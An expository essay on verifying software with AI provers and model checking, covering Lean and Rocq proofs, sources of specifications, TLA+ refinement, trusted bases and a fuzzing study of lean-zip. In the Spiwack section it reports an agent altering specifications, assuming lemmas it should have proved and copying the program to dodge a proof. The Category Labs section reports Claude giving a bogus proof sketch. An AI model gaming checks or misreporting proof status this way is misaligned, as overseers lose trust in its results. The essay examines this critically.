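In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) verified eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero. RISC Zero runs a program and issues a short cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly, which others can check without rerunning it. Plonky3 is a toolkit for building such systems. An error in either could make the certificates worthless without any visible failure.

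The method translates the Rust code into Lean with existing tools. Engineers then state a theorem about the translation, people and two AI provers write the proof, and the Lean kernel checks it. For one piece of Plonky3, the theorem completely determines the code's result by equating it with that of an operation defined in ArkLib, a public Lean library of cryptographic mathematics.

Another Plonky3 function decides how far to shrink a problem in each round. Sizes are powers of two, and the function returns how many powers to drop. It must respect a fixed maximum, must not go below the final size, and must not skip past the size at which the next input joins. The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about it:

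```
result ≤ the fixed maximum
result ≤ current size − final size     (as powers of two)
```

Suppose the current size is 2^10, the final size is 2^4, the next input joins at 2^8, and the maximum is 3. The correct result is 2. A faulty function that ignored the next input would return 3, which satisfies both inequalities. A function that always returned 0 would also satisfy them. The second theorem, as published, applies only when no further input is waiting.

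Klaus and colleagues also credit AI in detail only for these two theorems. People still had to find the loop invariants and prove the connection to ArkLib. The method can't handle unsafe Rust, which bypasses some of the language's memory checks. When the tools couldn't translate a function, the engineers sometimes simplified it, and a proof about the simplified version doesn't automatically apply to the original.

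Code can also differ from the published mathematics it is based on. Anthropic and its collaborators have released FlashProve, a prototype that certifies which language model produced a given reply. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol with proofs in Lean, and running code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anthropic does not promise that the three agree, so someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

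The same work is needed when a model writes the statements. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude read a paper on a cryptographic protocol and wrote the key definitions, the theorem statements and most of the proofs. Anyone can check the result against the paper, but until someone does, both the statements and the proofs depend on the same model's work.

### Standards and manuals

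In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) asked an AI system to build an interpreter for RV32I, the basic RISC-V instruction set. The interpreter imitates a processor in software. Given requirements in English, the system used Claude Opus 4.7 to write formal properties, code and proofs for 47 instructions within 30 minutes. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which another tool converted into 2,848 lines of C++. Nobody intervened after supplying the requirements.

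One of the instructions, JALR, jumps to a new address and saves the address to return to. The AI system wrote properties to this effect:

- One register receives the address of the next instruction.
- The program continues at the address held in another register plus an offset, rounded down to an even number.
- Memory and all other registers stay the same.

When the two registers are the same, the order of the steps matters. Suppose the instruction is at address 200, register 1 is used for both and holds 1,000, and the offset is 0. The program should continue at 1,000 and leave 204 in the register, since each instruction occupies four bytes. Code that saved the return address first would overwrite the 1,000 and continue at 204. The second property rules out this error only if it refers to the register's value before the instruction runs.

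The AI system got this right, but it wrote both the property and the code, so the proof would not expose a misreading of the manual that affected both. The 265 tests that the interpreter passed also came from a language model. A 12-hour fuzzing run with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes, but a jump to the wrong address does not always cause a crash. No proof covers the conversion to C++ or the code that handles input and output.

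Fang and Xiong also tried Dafny, and the AI system failed to finish within the same 30 minutes. They suggest that Rocq helped because it shows exactly what remains to be proved, whereas Dafny's solver often ran out of time. But this was a single comparison, and the benchmark results were far better in Dafny than in Lean, which is a proof assistant like Rocq.

RISC-V has an official formal description written in Sail, a language for describing processors. The Ethereum Foundation uses this description as the reference for Lean proofs about SP1, a system similar to RISC Zero. Proofs based on it don't rely on an AI model's interpretation of the manual. The description could also contain errors, but everyone who uses it has a reason to report them.

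When a company claims that its software follows a standard, it matters how much of the standard the proof covers. Symbolic Software reported in February 2026 that hpke-rs, another of Cryspen's libraries, did not check whether a shared secret was all zeros. RFC 9180 requires implementers to make this check and stop if it is. About a week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, on Cryspen's website, that the company had begun revising its documentation to state more exactly what its guarantees cover. A trace link from every "MUST" in the standard to a formal clause would have made the omission easy to see.

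### The old program

When developers rewrite a program in another language, they already have an exact description of what it should do, namely the old program. Theorem's *lf-lean* is a translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook, *Logical Foundations*, from Rocq into Lean. A tool called rocq-dove produces and checks the specification:

1. It derives from each Rocq statement a theorem that any faithful translation must satisfy.
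2. An AI model writes the Lean translation.
3. Another tool converts the Lean text back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The model proves that the original and the returned version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks the proof and confirms that it proves the required theorem and adds no unapproved assumptions.

Most of the difficulty is in defining "equivalent". Two data types are isomorphic if values can be converted from either type to the other and back without change. This test is too weak for logical statements, because any two true statements pass it. For example, 1 = 1 would count as a valid translation of a true theorem that a compiler is correct. The tool therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

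Models translated 1,237 of the statements on their own. Six hard statements blocked another 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then completed the 33. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years of work, but nobody has tested that estimate by doing the job by hand. The equivalence proofs total about 215,000 lines, for 6,000 lines of Rocq and 25,000 lines of Lean.

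The models also needed the work split into small pieces. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, so the tool supplied finished translations of the earlier statements. No model succeeded when it had to translate more than nine dependencies at once.

People have to review the definition of equivalence only once, and the tool can then generate a specification for any other Rocq program. Getting a specification from an old program therefore takes unusually little work. But the evidence so far comes from a textbook, which Theorem acknowledges is not real-world software engineering.

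Equivalence also preserves faults. If a company rewrote the clock-hour pump in Rust and proved that the two programs behaved identically, the new pump would give the same overdoses. An old program also can't specify how a feature it never had should behave, although the proof could still cover everything that was supposed to stay the same.

### Properties written by engineers

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, had no specification for one of its main safety mechanisms. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions slightly before executing them, so when they accept a transaction, they have only an older balance for the sender's account. The sender may have spent the money since. The mechanism reserves 10 units of Monad's currency in each account so that the sender can still pay the transaction fee, but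 an exception lets some accounts spend everything.

The engineers' main property, fee solvency, is that every accepted transaction can pay at least its fee when its turn comes. If one can't, the whole chain can stop. Proving fee solvency in Rocq took four person-weeks in July 2025, mostly before AI models were much help. The proof covered a model of the mechanism and assumed seven facts about how transactions affect accounts. Category Labs later proved that the C++ function for checking balances matches the model. The Rust code that accepts transactions still has no proof.

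Work on the proof exposed a fault in the design before anyone wrote the code. For each transaction, the design checked only the sender's balance. But Bob could send a transaction that called a program attached to Alice's account, and that program could empty the account. If the system had already accepted a transaction from Alice, she could no longer pay for it. In June 2026, Category Labs gave the original design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed this fault but found a subtler one.

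Another fault was in the C++ code, which the proof about the model did not cover. It crashed one computer on the test network before the engineers fixed it. Claude missed this fault in repeated reviews. The engineers then gave Claude a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, and Claude produced a bogus one. When they asked for a counterexample instead, Claude found the fault.

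This last result is useful because Claude needed only the specification, not a finished proof. Category Labs found that agents often spent days on a proof, sometimes of a statement that was false, but could find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. A company that can't afford a full proof could still write the specification and have a model look for counterexamples.

The comparison with ordinary AI review is weaker evidence. It is Category Labs' own account, and the proof work had first turned up some of the bugs. It also includes only a few trials, and the company warns that the sample is too small. In one case, a newer Claude model found a bug by ordinary review that an older one had found only while attempting a proof. Axiom describes a flaw in Orchard, a privacy protocol of the cryptocurrency Zcash, that went unnoticed through four years of testing and audits until a researcher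 found it with one of Anthropic's models. AI review can therefore find serious faults, though it missed some at Category Labs.

Fee solvency is not a sufficient requirement, since a blockchain that accepted no transactions would satisfy it. An internal review later found that Monad was cancelling some transactions needlessly. The engineers then described another property that would have prevented this by allowing the system to cancel a transaction only if letting it through could leave a later one unable to pay. They had thought carefully about what could go wrong, but they noticed this requirement only after their system had violated it.

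### An experiment in writing only specifications

In *Are we formal proofs yet*, Spiwack (2026) tested what it would be like to write specifications and leave everything else to an AI agent. He works for the software company Tweag and wrote his doctoral thesis on proofs of programs. He tried this on a small SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. He wrote the specifications in Rocq, along with a tiny amount of code, and the agent wrote the rest.

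A SAT solver is well suited to verification because its purpose is easy to state exactly. If the program returns values, they must make the formula true, and if it reports that none exist, there must be none. However, the proof also needed an invariant about 50 lines long, which its human author got wrong at first. The agent spent a long time trying to prove the wrong version before he found the missing parts.

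Spiwack found this approach much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but slower than writing the program without a proof. He almost always used up his weekly allowance of AI tokens in less than two days. He guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much as the code. One proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines, and he has no idea what is in it.

He also had to watch the agent closely, because it changed specifications and assumed lemmas that it should have proved. Once it made a complete copy of the program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. He recommends keeping the statements that matter in a separate place, where changes are easy to notice. The specification didn't determine how the program should work internally, so he still had to read the code to check whether it was needlessly slow.

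Spiwack found no useful specification for the command-line interface or for the parser, which reads the user's formula. If the parser misread "and" as "or", the verified solver would correctly solve a formula the user didn't write.

Spiwack ran one small experiment, as he acknowledges, and the larger projects show that agents can handle much longer proofs. But those projects don't answer his main objection. Sun and colleagues started with contracts, Theorem with a finished book, and Anthropic with tests, whereas Spiwack had to write his specification from scratch, as most developers of new software would.

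### Which software has a specification to start from

Some kinds of software are much better suited to proof than others. The last column of the table lists faults that a proof based on each source could miss.

| Kind of software | Possible source | What a proof could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries that read files or network data | Fuzz tests | Wrong results that cause no crash |
| Compression and storage formats | The rule that decoding must return the original, as in the lean-zip proof | Poor compression; slow code |
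| Cryptographic arithmetic | Published mathematics | Errors in the application around it |
| Processor interpreters and network protocols | A standard, preferably with an official formal version | Clauses that nobody formalized |
| Translations and rewrites | The old program | Faults in the old program |
| Payment systems and medical devices | Properties written by engineers | Requirements that the engineers overlooked |
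| User interfaces and new business features | Usually only conversations and short written requests | Almost anything |

The last row probably describes much of the code that companies now ask AI models to write. When a company asks for a more helpful booking page, no published definition or older page shows exactly what "more helpful" should mean. Even a careful team would miss something, because designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use an application, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*.

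June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that having an AI model write the specification brings back the danger of false security. Testing the finished software is still worthwhile even when experts write the specification. According to the same article, the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults.

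Parts of a program can have a complete specification even when the whole program doesn't. Engineers can state and prove that the booking page doesn't crash, doesn't show one customer's details to another, and adds up prices correctly, without defining what makes the page helpful. For the infusion pump, they can use a published standard as the specification for its encryption and the old display code as the specification for a rewrite. But they can't find out what this hospital means by "in any hour" from a standard or an earlier program.

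## Checking code against a model of system behaviour

A proof about a function usually covers one call at a time, as if nothing else were running. But much software does several things at once. A program may run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that share the same memory. A distributed system consists of computers exchanging messages, which can arrive late or not at all. Some faults appear only when events happen in a particular order. In GCC's libgomp, a library for running one program on several processor cores, a thread could wake up, fail to detect waiting work and go back to sleep, freezing the whole program. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fault had been in the code since 2021.

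To find such faults, engineers can describe the whole system as a state machine and have a model checker try every order of events.

### States, actions and properties

TLA+ is a common language for such models, and Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SysMoBench* as the de facto standard for concurrent and distributed systems. A TLA+ model has variables, a formula for their initial values, and a set of actions. Each action is a formula that relates the state before a step to the state after it, with a prime marking a variable's value after the step. For example, `total' = total + 3` describes a step that increases `total` by 3. An action can also include conditions that the current state must meet for the action to happen.

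An invariant is a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "the total is at most 5 mL". A temporal property concerns a whole run of the system, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". No invariant can replace this second property, because a pump that leaves every request waiting never enters a forbidden state. A safety property specifies what must never happen, and a liveness property specifies what must eventually happen. Proving liveness usually requires a fairness assumption, such as that a thread able to take its next step will eventually take it.

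TLC is the most widely used model checker for TLA+. The number of reachable states grows very quickly with the number of variables, so engineers normally give TLC a small version of the system, with perhaps three servers instead of fifty.

### Two requests at once

Suppose a new version of the pump checks each dose before giving it. The hour's total is 2 mL and the limit is 5 mL. Two requests for 3 mL arrive together, one from the patient's button and one from a nurse's screen, and a separate thread handles each. Each thread reads the total and gives the dose if that total plus 3 mL is at most 5 mL. The TLA+ model below describes this code, ignoring the sensor's error and the time a dose takes. The variable `pc` records how far each request has got.

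```
Init ==
  /\ total = 2
  /\ seen = [r \in {"A", "B"} |-> 0]
  /\ pc   = [r \in {"A", "B"} |-> "read"]

Read(r) ==
  /\ pc[r] = "read"
  /\ seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![r] = total]
  /\ pc'   = [pc EXCEPT ![r] = "decide"]
  /\ UNCHANGED total

Decide(r) ==
  /\ pc[r] = "decide"
  /\ total' = IF seen[r] + 3 <= 5 THEN total + 3 ELSE total
  /\ pc'    = [pc EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
  /\ UNCHANGED seen

Next  == \E r \in {"A", "B"} : Read(r) \/ Decide(r)
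Limit == total <= 5
```

`Next` means that at each step either request may take its next action. The four actions can happen in six different orders, which lead through 13 distinct states. If one request finishes before the other starts, the later one reads 5 and the pump refuses it. In the other four orders, both requests read the total before either changes it. TLC would report a violation of `Limit` like this:

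| Step | Result | `total` | A has read | B has read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | | |
| `Read(A)` | | 2 | 2 | |
| `Read(B)` | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `Decide(A)` | 2 + 3 = 5, so A's dose goes ahead | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| `Decide(B)` | 2 + 3 = 5, so B's dose goes ahead | **8** | 2 | 2 |

A proof of the function that handles one request misses this. Its Hoare triple is:

```
{ total ≤ 5 }
seen := total;  if seen + 3 ≤ 5 then total := total + 3
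{ total ≤ 5 }
```

The triple is provable because `seen` equals `total` after the first assignment, so if `seen + 3` is at most 5, `total + 3` is too. The proof depends on nothing else changing `total` between the two statements. When B's thread runs at the same time, A's dose makes B's copy of the total out of date. Proving the function again for B repeats the same assumption. Proof methods for concurrent code require a statement of what the other threads may do in the meantime.

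The repair is to make the check and the addition a single step:

```
Request(r) ==
  /\ pc[r] = "read"
  /\ total' = IF total + 3 <= 5 THEN total + 3 ELSE total
  /\ pc'    = [pc EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
  /\ UNCHANGED seen
```

Whichever request goes first now raises the total to 5, and the pump refuses the other. The code needs a lock to keep the second thread out until the first has finished. If the programmer forgets the lock, TLC's result is still correct for the model, but it doesn't apply to the code.

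### Refinement and trace validation

Refinement is the exact relation that rules this out. Choose a function f that turns each state of the running code into a state of the formal model by dropping the details that the model leaves out. The code refines the model if f maps its initial states to initial states of the model, and every step meets this condition:

```
for every step from s to t that the code can take:
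    f(s) to f(t) is an allowed step of the model,   or   f(s) = f(t)
```

The second possibility, in which the model's state doesn't change, is called stuttering. Updating the pump's display and taking the lock are examples. In the pump without a lock, the step in which B's dose goes ahead raises `total` from 5 to 8. The repaired model allows only a refusal when `total` is 5, so refinement fails at that step.

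If the code refines the model, any invariant that TLC has established for the model also holds for the code's states when f maps them to model states. The same isn't necessarily true of liveness properties, because a program that does nothing maps to endless stuttering and still satisfies the condition above. Engineers therefore have to prove separately that the code makes progress.

Refinement covers every step the code could take, so proving it takes a lot of work. Category Labs, for example, has used proof to match only part of its code to its formal model.

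Trace validation is an alternative that takes less work. Engineers add logging to the code, run it, and check that the formal model allows each step in the resulting log, or trace. This covers only the logged runs. Suppose the log shows one request taking the pump from 2 mL to 5 mL and the pump then refusing the other. That fits the repaired model, but a pump without a lock produces the same log whenever the two requests happen not to overlap. The overlap might last only microseconds, so many test runs could miss it.

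Trace validation also accepts a model that allows too much. A pump model in which `total` can change to any number would fit every log. Cheng, Su and colleagues saw AI agents do this while building formal models for Specula, their bug-finding system. One agent was modelling Kudu, a data store whose servers keep copies of the same list of changes. To make a log fit the model, the agent let a server overwrite the end of its list unconditionally. The model then also allowed a late message to delete changes that the system had already confirmed. Specula therefore model-checks each repaired model against invariants, and this check exposed the error.

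### Grading AI-written models against logs

SysMoBench tests whether AI models can write faithful formal models of existing systems. It has eleven tasks, each based on a system's source code. Four systems come from the Asterinas operating system: three kinds of lock and a ring buffer. Another four are distributed programs: Etcd's and Redis's implementations of Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on a list of changes; Xline's replication protocol; and ZooKeeper's method of electing a leader. A compiler called PGo generated the remaining three, a queue, a lock service and a key-value store. Grading has four stages:

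1. **Syntax.** A parser checks that the TLA+ is well formed.
2. **Runtime.** TLC runs the formal model and looks for errors.
3. **Conformance.** The grader compares the formal model with logs of the real system.
4. **Invariants.** TLC checks properties that experts wrote in advance. A language model adapts them to the variable names in each formal model.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, an article by the benchmark's team, explains how conformance is now graded. The grader cuts each log into windows, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. For the pump, one window might be "total 2 mL; request for 3 mL; total 5 mL". The formal model passes if its version of the action leads from the first state to the second. Each action gets its own score, so engineers can see which ones are modelled incorrectly.

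In the 2025 tests, four AI models all scored at least 80% for conformance on the spinlock, the simplest system. On Etcd's Raft code, three of them produced invalid TLA+. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, reached the conformance stage and scored 7.69%, or 15.38% when an agent translated the code statement by statement. Across the benchmark, the AI-written TLA+ models violated 8.3% of the safety properties but 41.9% of the liveness properties.

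The team later tested eleven newer AI models. Their syntax was almost perfect, but the leading ones averaged only about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. They tended to reproduce textbook versions of a protocol. When asked to model Etcd, Claude wrote something close to the appendix of the original Raft paper. In ZooKeeper, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude Sonnet's formal model kept both, so any later step that counted votes could reach a state the real program never enters.

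Those averages are for AI models without specialised tools. According to SIGOPS, Specula achieves full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's current tasks. Its agents add logging to the code, replay the logs, run TLC and revise the formal model until the results agree. The same team developed Specula and the benchmark, so an outside test would be useful. A blog review, *SysMoBench* (2026), notes that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election, so high scores may be weak evidence of performance on other kinds of software.

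Like any trace validation result, even a full conformance score covers only the behaviour recorded in the logs. In one run, the logs did not include one way of taking an Asterinas lock, so the grader could not check that part of the formal model.

### Whether code can serve as the specification

AI models are trained on far more JavaScript than TLA+, so they might write better specifications in JavaScript. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) tried this on his own restaurant's payment system. The register, the card terminal and the payment company have to agree on whether a customer has paid, but the register can't contact the terminal directly, so it checks the payment company's servers for updates every two seconds.

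Dubray ran 23 scripted scenarios through an instrumented copy of the real code, using an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. The logs gave 101 windows, each recording seven values, such as the payment's status and amount. Seven AI models then read about 3,000 lines of source code and described the system's steps in three forms:

- a plain JavaScript function, `next`, that takes a state and an action and returns the new state;
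- a JavaScript module built with a library for SAM, Dubray's own pattern for structuring programs;
- a TLA+ model with the same seven variables.

Each AI model made five attempts at each form, for a total of 105 specifications. The table gives the average share of windows passed. The last column leaves out windows on which the TLA+ version gave no result to grade.

| AI model | Plain function | SAM | TLA+ | TLA+, gradable windows |
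|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 88.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8% | 0% | 79.6% | 97.1% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 97.0% | 79.6% | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| devstral-2512 | 92.7% | 58.2% | 65.7% | 96.6% |
| labs-leanstral-1-5 | 87.7% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 57.8% |

The plain JavaScript function was best or tied for best with every AI model. SAM, which is also JavaScript, did much worse with the weaker models. Haiku got most of the payment rules right in SAM but scored zero because it connected the actions to the library incorrectly, so none of them ran. Dubray concludes that the form of the specification matters, not the language.

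The grading method also put TLA+ at a disadvantage. People writing TLA+ often express a refused request as an action that can't happen in the current state. The grader required every logged action to produce a next state, even one identical to the current state, so it counted such windows as failures in the main score. Under refinement, a refused request would be a stuttering step. The last column removes this effect, and the Claude models' scores there are close to their JavaScript scores. Two of the Mistral models still did much worse in TLA+. They made some of the same mistakes about payments as in JavaScript, and some of their specifications did not parse.

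The plain function did less well on a harder task. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four Claude models write plain functions and reports that all 40 for a spinlock and a lock service passed every stage, but none of the 20 for Etcd's Raft code did. Replaying the logs showed that most of the 20 got the voting rule wrong. Four of Fable 5's five functions matched all 97 logged windows but failed an invariant. They let a server mark as confirmed entries that were not yet in its list, if it received a message that a correct leader would never send. No log contained such a message, so only a search through the possible states could find the error.

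Dubray leaves open whether code can match or exceed TLA+ as a specification language. The plain function may have done better because code is a good medium for specifications, or because it gives AI models fewer chances to make mistakes. The payment code contained an explicit table of states and allowed changes, so writing `next` was partly a matter of copying it. Claude had also written that code, which may have helped the Claude models read it.

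On this evidence, ordinary code can serve as the part of a specification that describes each step. A function such as `next` doesn't define which results are forbidden or what must eventually happen, so somebody still has to write the invariants and temporal properties. Dubray calls such specifications "checkable" because a program can use them to replay logs and explore a limited number of states. His tools did not check liveness or produce proofs.

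Dubray used TLC and a separate TLA+ model to check the safety of the payment system itself. Dubray found that the code handled normal cases correctly but had seven gaps in how it handled failures. In one, a staff member cancels an order while the register's request for a charge is still on its way. There is no charge to cancel yet, so when the charge appears, the customer can still pay it even though the register shows the order as cancelled.

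Another fault can charge a customer twice. The register wrongly records a payment as declined while the charge is still open, staff try again, and the customer can then pay both charges. The first TLA+ model couldn't include a second charge because it covered only one payment attempt. Dubray found the fault after extending the model to two attempts, just as the pump's double dose appears only in a model with two requests.

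### Models derived from the code

In Lean Squad, which Syme described in April 2026, AI agents derive a formal model from a repository and document how it corresponds to the code. The proofs cover only the model, so a person has to compare the document with the code. For example, if the agents read pump code that has no lock, they might model the check and the addition as one step and write that this matches the code. The theorem that the total never exceeds 5 mL would be correct for the model, but it would not establish that limit for the code because the documented match would be false.

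Deriving the formal model from the code can also make the check circular. If the code has a counter that resets on the clock hour, an accurate model of it will have one too. The code can then refine the model and pass every comparison with the logs, but this shows only that the code matches a model derived from it.

Invariants can be circular in the same way. Specula's agents must cite evidence for each invariant they write, and 87% of the invariants cite the code or its comments. Only 20% cite documentation or published literature (an invariant can have several sources). The agents found that a MongoDB server can be set to report a change as confirmed before it is on disk, so they replaced the usual Raft invariant, which requires confirmed changes to be on disk, with a weaker one that allows this. MongoDB's developers had deliberately allowed early confirmation to save time. A customer who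 needs every confirmed change to survive a power cut would still want the stronger invariant, and the database would violate it.

Test equipment can share the code's mistakes as well. In Dubray's payment study, the emulator and the payment code came from the same repository, and the same author and family of AI models produced both. When the register sends a duplicate request, the code expects a certain field in the reply to contain the existing payment's number. The emulator supplied that field, but when Dubray tried the payment company's own test service, the reply did not include it. The code for recovering from duplicates would therefore never have run against the real service, although every test with the emulator had agreed with it. A perfect score on the 101 windows shows that a specification matches the code as it behaves with the emulator.

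The reply to the circularity objection is that people can check a derived model against requirements that don't come from the code. The pump model with separate `Read` and `Decide` actions accurately describes faulty code, and TLC finds the overdose because `Limit` comes from the hospital. If the agents had also taken the limit from the code, they might have written "no dose goes ahead unless the total that its thread read was at most 2 mL", which is true in all six orders.

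This reply is strong if the model is accurate where it matters and the requirement is independent. SysMoBench partly meets the second condition because experts write its invariants. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) examines another route, in which AI models write TLA+ from natural-language descriptions. It also mentions work by Gregory Terzian that uses a finished TLA+ specification to guide an AI model in writing Rust. Because the specification comes first, it can't inherit a fault from the code, though it can still misstate what people want.

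A derived model can be useful even without an outside requirement, because different parts of a program may be inconsistent with each other. In libgomp, Specula found that one way of waking a thread marked its work as pending and another didn't. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, it found that one module notified other components when a group of devices started but not when it shut down. Cheng, Su and colleagues report 249 bugs in 48 systems, at a median of $57 and 3.7 hours per system. They had reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68.

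Specula also tries to reproduce each violation in the real program. In the 14 systems that the team checked with the latest version, it reproduced all 136 reported bugs, although two had no serious consequences. For the pump, an engineer could delay one thread after it reads the total, press both buttons and measure 8 mL in a cylinder. That measurement would be convincing even to someone who didn't trust the formal model. When TLC finds no violation, there is nothing to reproduce, so the engineer has to rely on the model having the same steps as the code. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Specula can't guarantee this.

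## What an accepted proof takes for granted

An accepted proof that `LimitMotor` meets its clauses applies to the program as the prover's language describes it. In use, compiled code running on a real machine controls the motor attached to the patient. Premise 4 is therefore that the checker, the compiler and the machine behave as the proof assumes.

### The layers of the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof's conclusion to be true of the running program. For the pump, it has seven layers.

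| Layer | What the proof takes for granted | A possible fault in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification text** | The checker saw the clause that the engineers approved. | Someone has changed the threshold from 48,800 units to 488,000, which is 48.8 mL. |
| **Proof checker** | It accepts only valid proofs. | It accepts a proof about a function that never stops the motor. |
| **Translation into the prover's language** | The translated program behaves like the source code. | The translator turns a 16-bit total into an unlimited integer, which hides the overflow. |
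| **Compiler** | The machine code does what the source code says. | An optimisation removes the comparison with 48,800. |
| **Runtime library** | Arrays, numbers and memory behave as their definitions say. | Storing a new reading overwrites the memory next to the store. |
| **Operating system** | The program gets its turn on time, and nothing else changes its memory. | Another task holds up the loop for a minute while the motor delivers 0.6 mL. |
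| **Hardware** | The processor and memory follow their manuals. | One bit of the total flips, so 48,900 becomes 16,132 and the motor keeps running. |

Engineers have some choice about which layers to trust. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean. Those proofs depend on Aeneas and on the Rust compiler. SampCert, a set of programs that draw the random noise used to protect private data, was first written in Lean, and its developers wrote a tool to convert it into the code they deployed. According to slides from the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, SampCert's proofs therefore depend on that tool but not on Lean's compiler. Anthropic's proofs about RISC-V machine code don't depend on the compiler either, but they do depend on an accurate mathematical description of the processor.

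The checker is a program too, so it depends on a compiler, a runtime and hardware. Since September 2026, Lean's build has rejected older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. According to that month's release notes, faults in those versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no proof can cover the items at the bottom of this table. He reasoned that a proof can settle what is true of an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

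He was arguing against Hoare's claim that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise (1989) quotes the claim in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*.

Ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and saying that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised one. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is never conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless. He objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program performs.

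Barwise reports that other critics tried to narrow the gap. Bevier, Smith and Young pointed out that a proof can extend down to a computer's logic gates, where a physical gate differs very little from its mathematical description. Barwise himself thought that Fetzer's opponents had blurred the distinction between a model and the thing it describes, which Fetzer kept clear, at least for computers. Barwise called this mistake the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem about a program is a theorem about a mathematical model of the computer, and experience shows how well the model fits, as it does for the equations bridge builders use.

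In the terms of the reference model, Fetzer correctly argues that M, the machine, is an assumption of the proof, and none of the replies refutes this. But engineers can break M into separate claims and test each one. A recent example is Lean's treatment of floating-point numbers, the usual computer approximation to decimals. Until August 2026, these numbers had no logical definition in Lean, so users could prove almost nothing about them. Lean's release notes for that month describe a new definition, which the developers compared with the processor's own arithmetic on a standard collection of test cases. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs, too many to test, so the tests support the match but don't prove it.

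The reply is weakest where people have listed an assumption but not tested it, or have never listed it. An April 2026 experiment with a file compression library exposed one fault of each kind.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

The library, lean-zip, is a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. One of its main theorems says, in effect:

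```
for every sequence of bytes d smaller than 1 GiB, and every compression level k:
    decompress(compress(d, k)) = d
```

(1 GiB is 2^30 bytes. In a later version that the Lean FRO's slides show, the caller sets the limit.)

The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code, along with lean-zip's links to the original C library. This left the verified program unchanged, because proofs don't run. It also kept the tester, a Claude agent, from learning that the code had proofs, which might have led it to give up early.

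Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, on compression and on five ways of unpacking files. It built special versions of the program that stop at the first memory error, and it wrote 48 files by hand to imitate attacks that had worked on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program. The faults behind them were both outside the verified code:

- **A memory overflow in Lean's runtime.** For an absurdly large request, the runtime's calculation of how much memory to reserve wrapped round to a small number, much as the pump's 16-bit total does. The program then read more data into the space than it could hold. The fault was in every version of Lean released up to then, so it affected other programs as well.
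- **A denial of service in the archive parser.** This part of lean-zip reads the headers of ZIP files, and it believed whatever size a header claimed. A tiny file claiming to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the claimed size with the size of the file first.

Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's parser, which relied on an unstated assumption that headers are accurate. Everyone had, by contrast, listed the runtime as a trusted part. An oversized request reached the runtime through the same parser, so one header check would have blocked both faults in lean-zip, but the runtime fault would have remained for other programs.

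The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, which the blogger considers the more remarkable result. This is good evidence about the code but weaker evidence about the proofs, because Lean protects ordinary programs from most memory errors even without proofs. Claude itself credited Lean's type system in its assessment. The theorem rules out wrong output bytes, but the reported findings were all crashes and memory faults. Detecting a decompressor that silently returned the wrong bytes would have required a different test.

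The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. An attacker can send anything, so a user who unpacks files from strangers needs further theorems about malformed input.

### Other verified systems

An earlier study of compilers found a similar division. Yang and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers, and tried it on CompCert, the compiler with a proof in Rocq. According to kirancodes.me, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but found some in its unverified front end.

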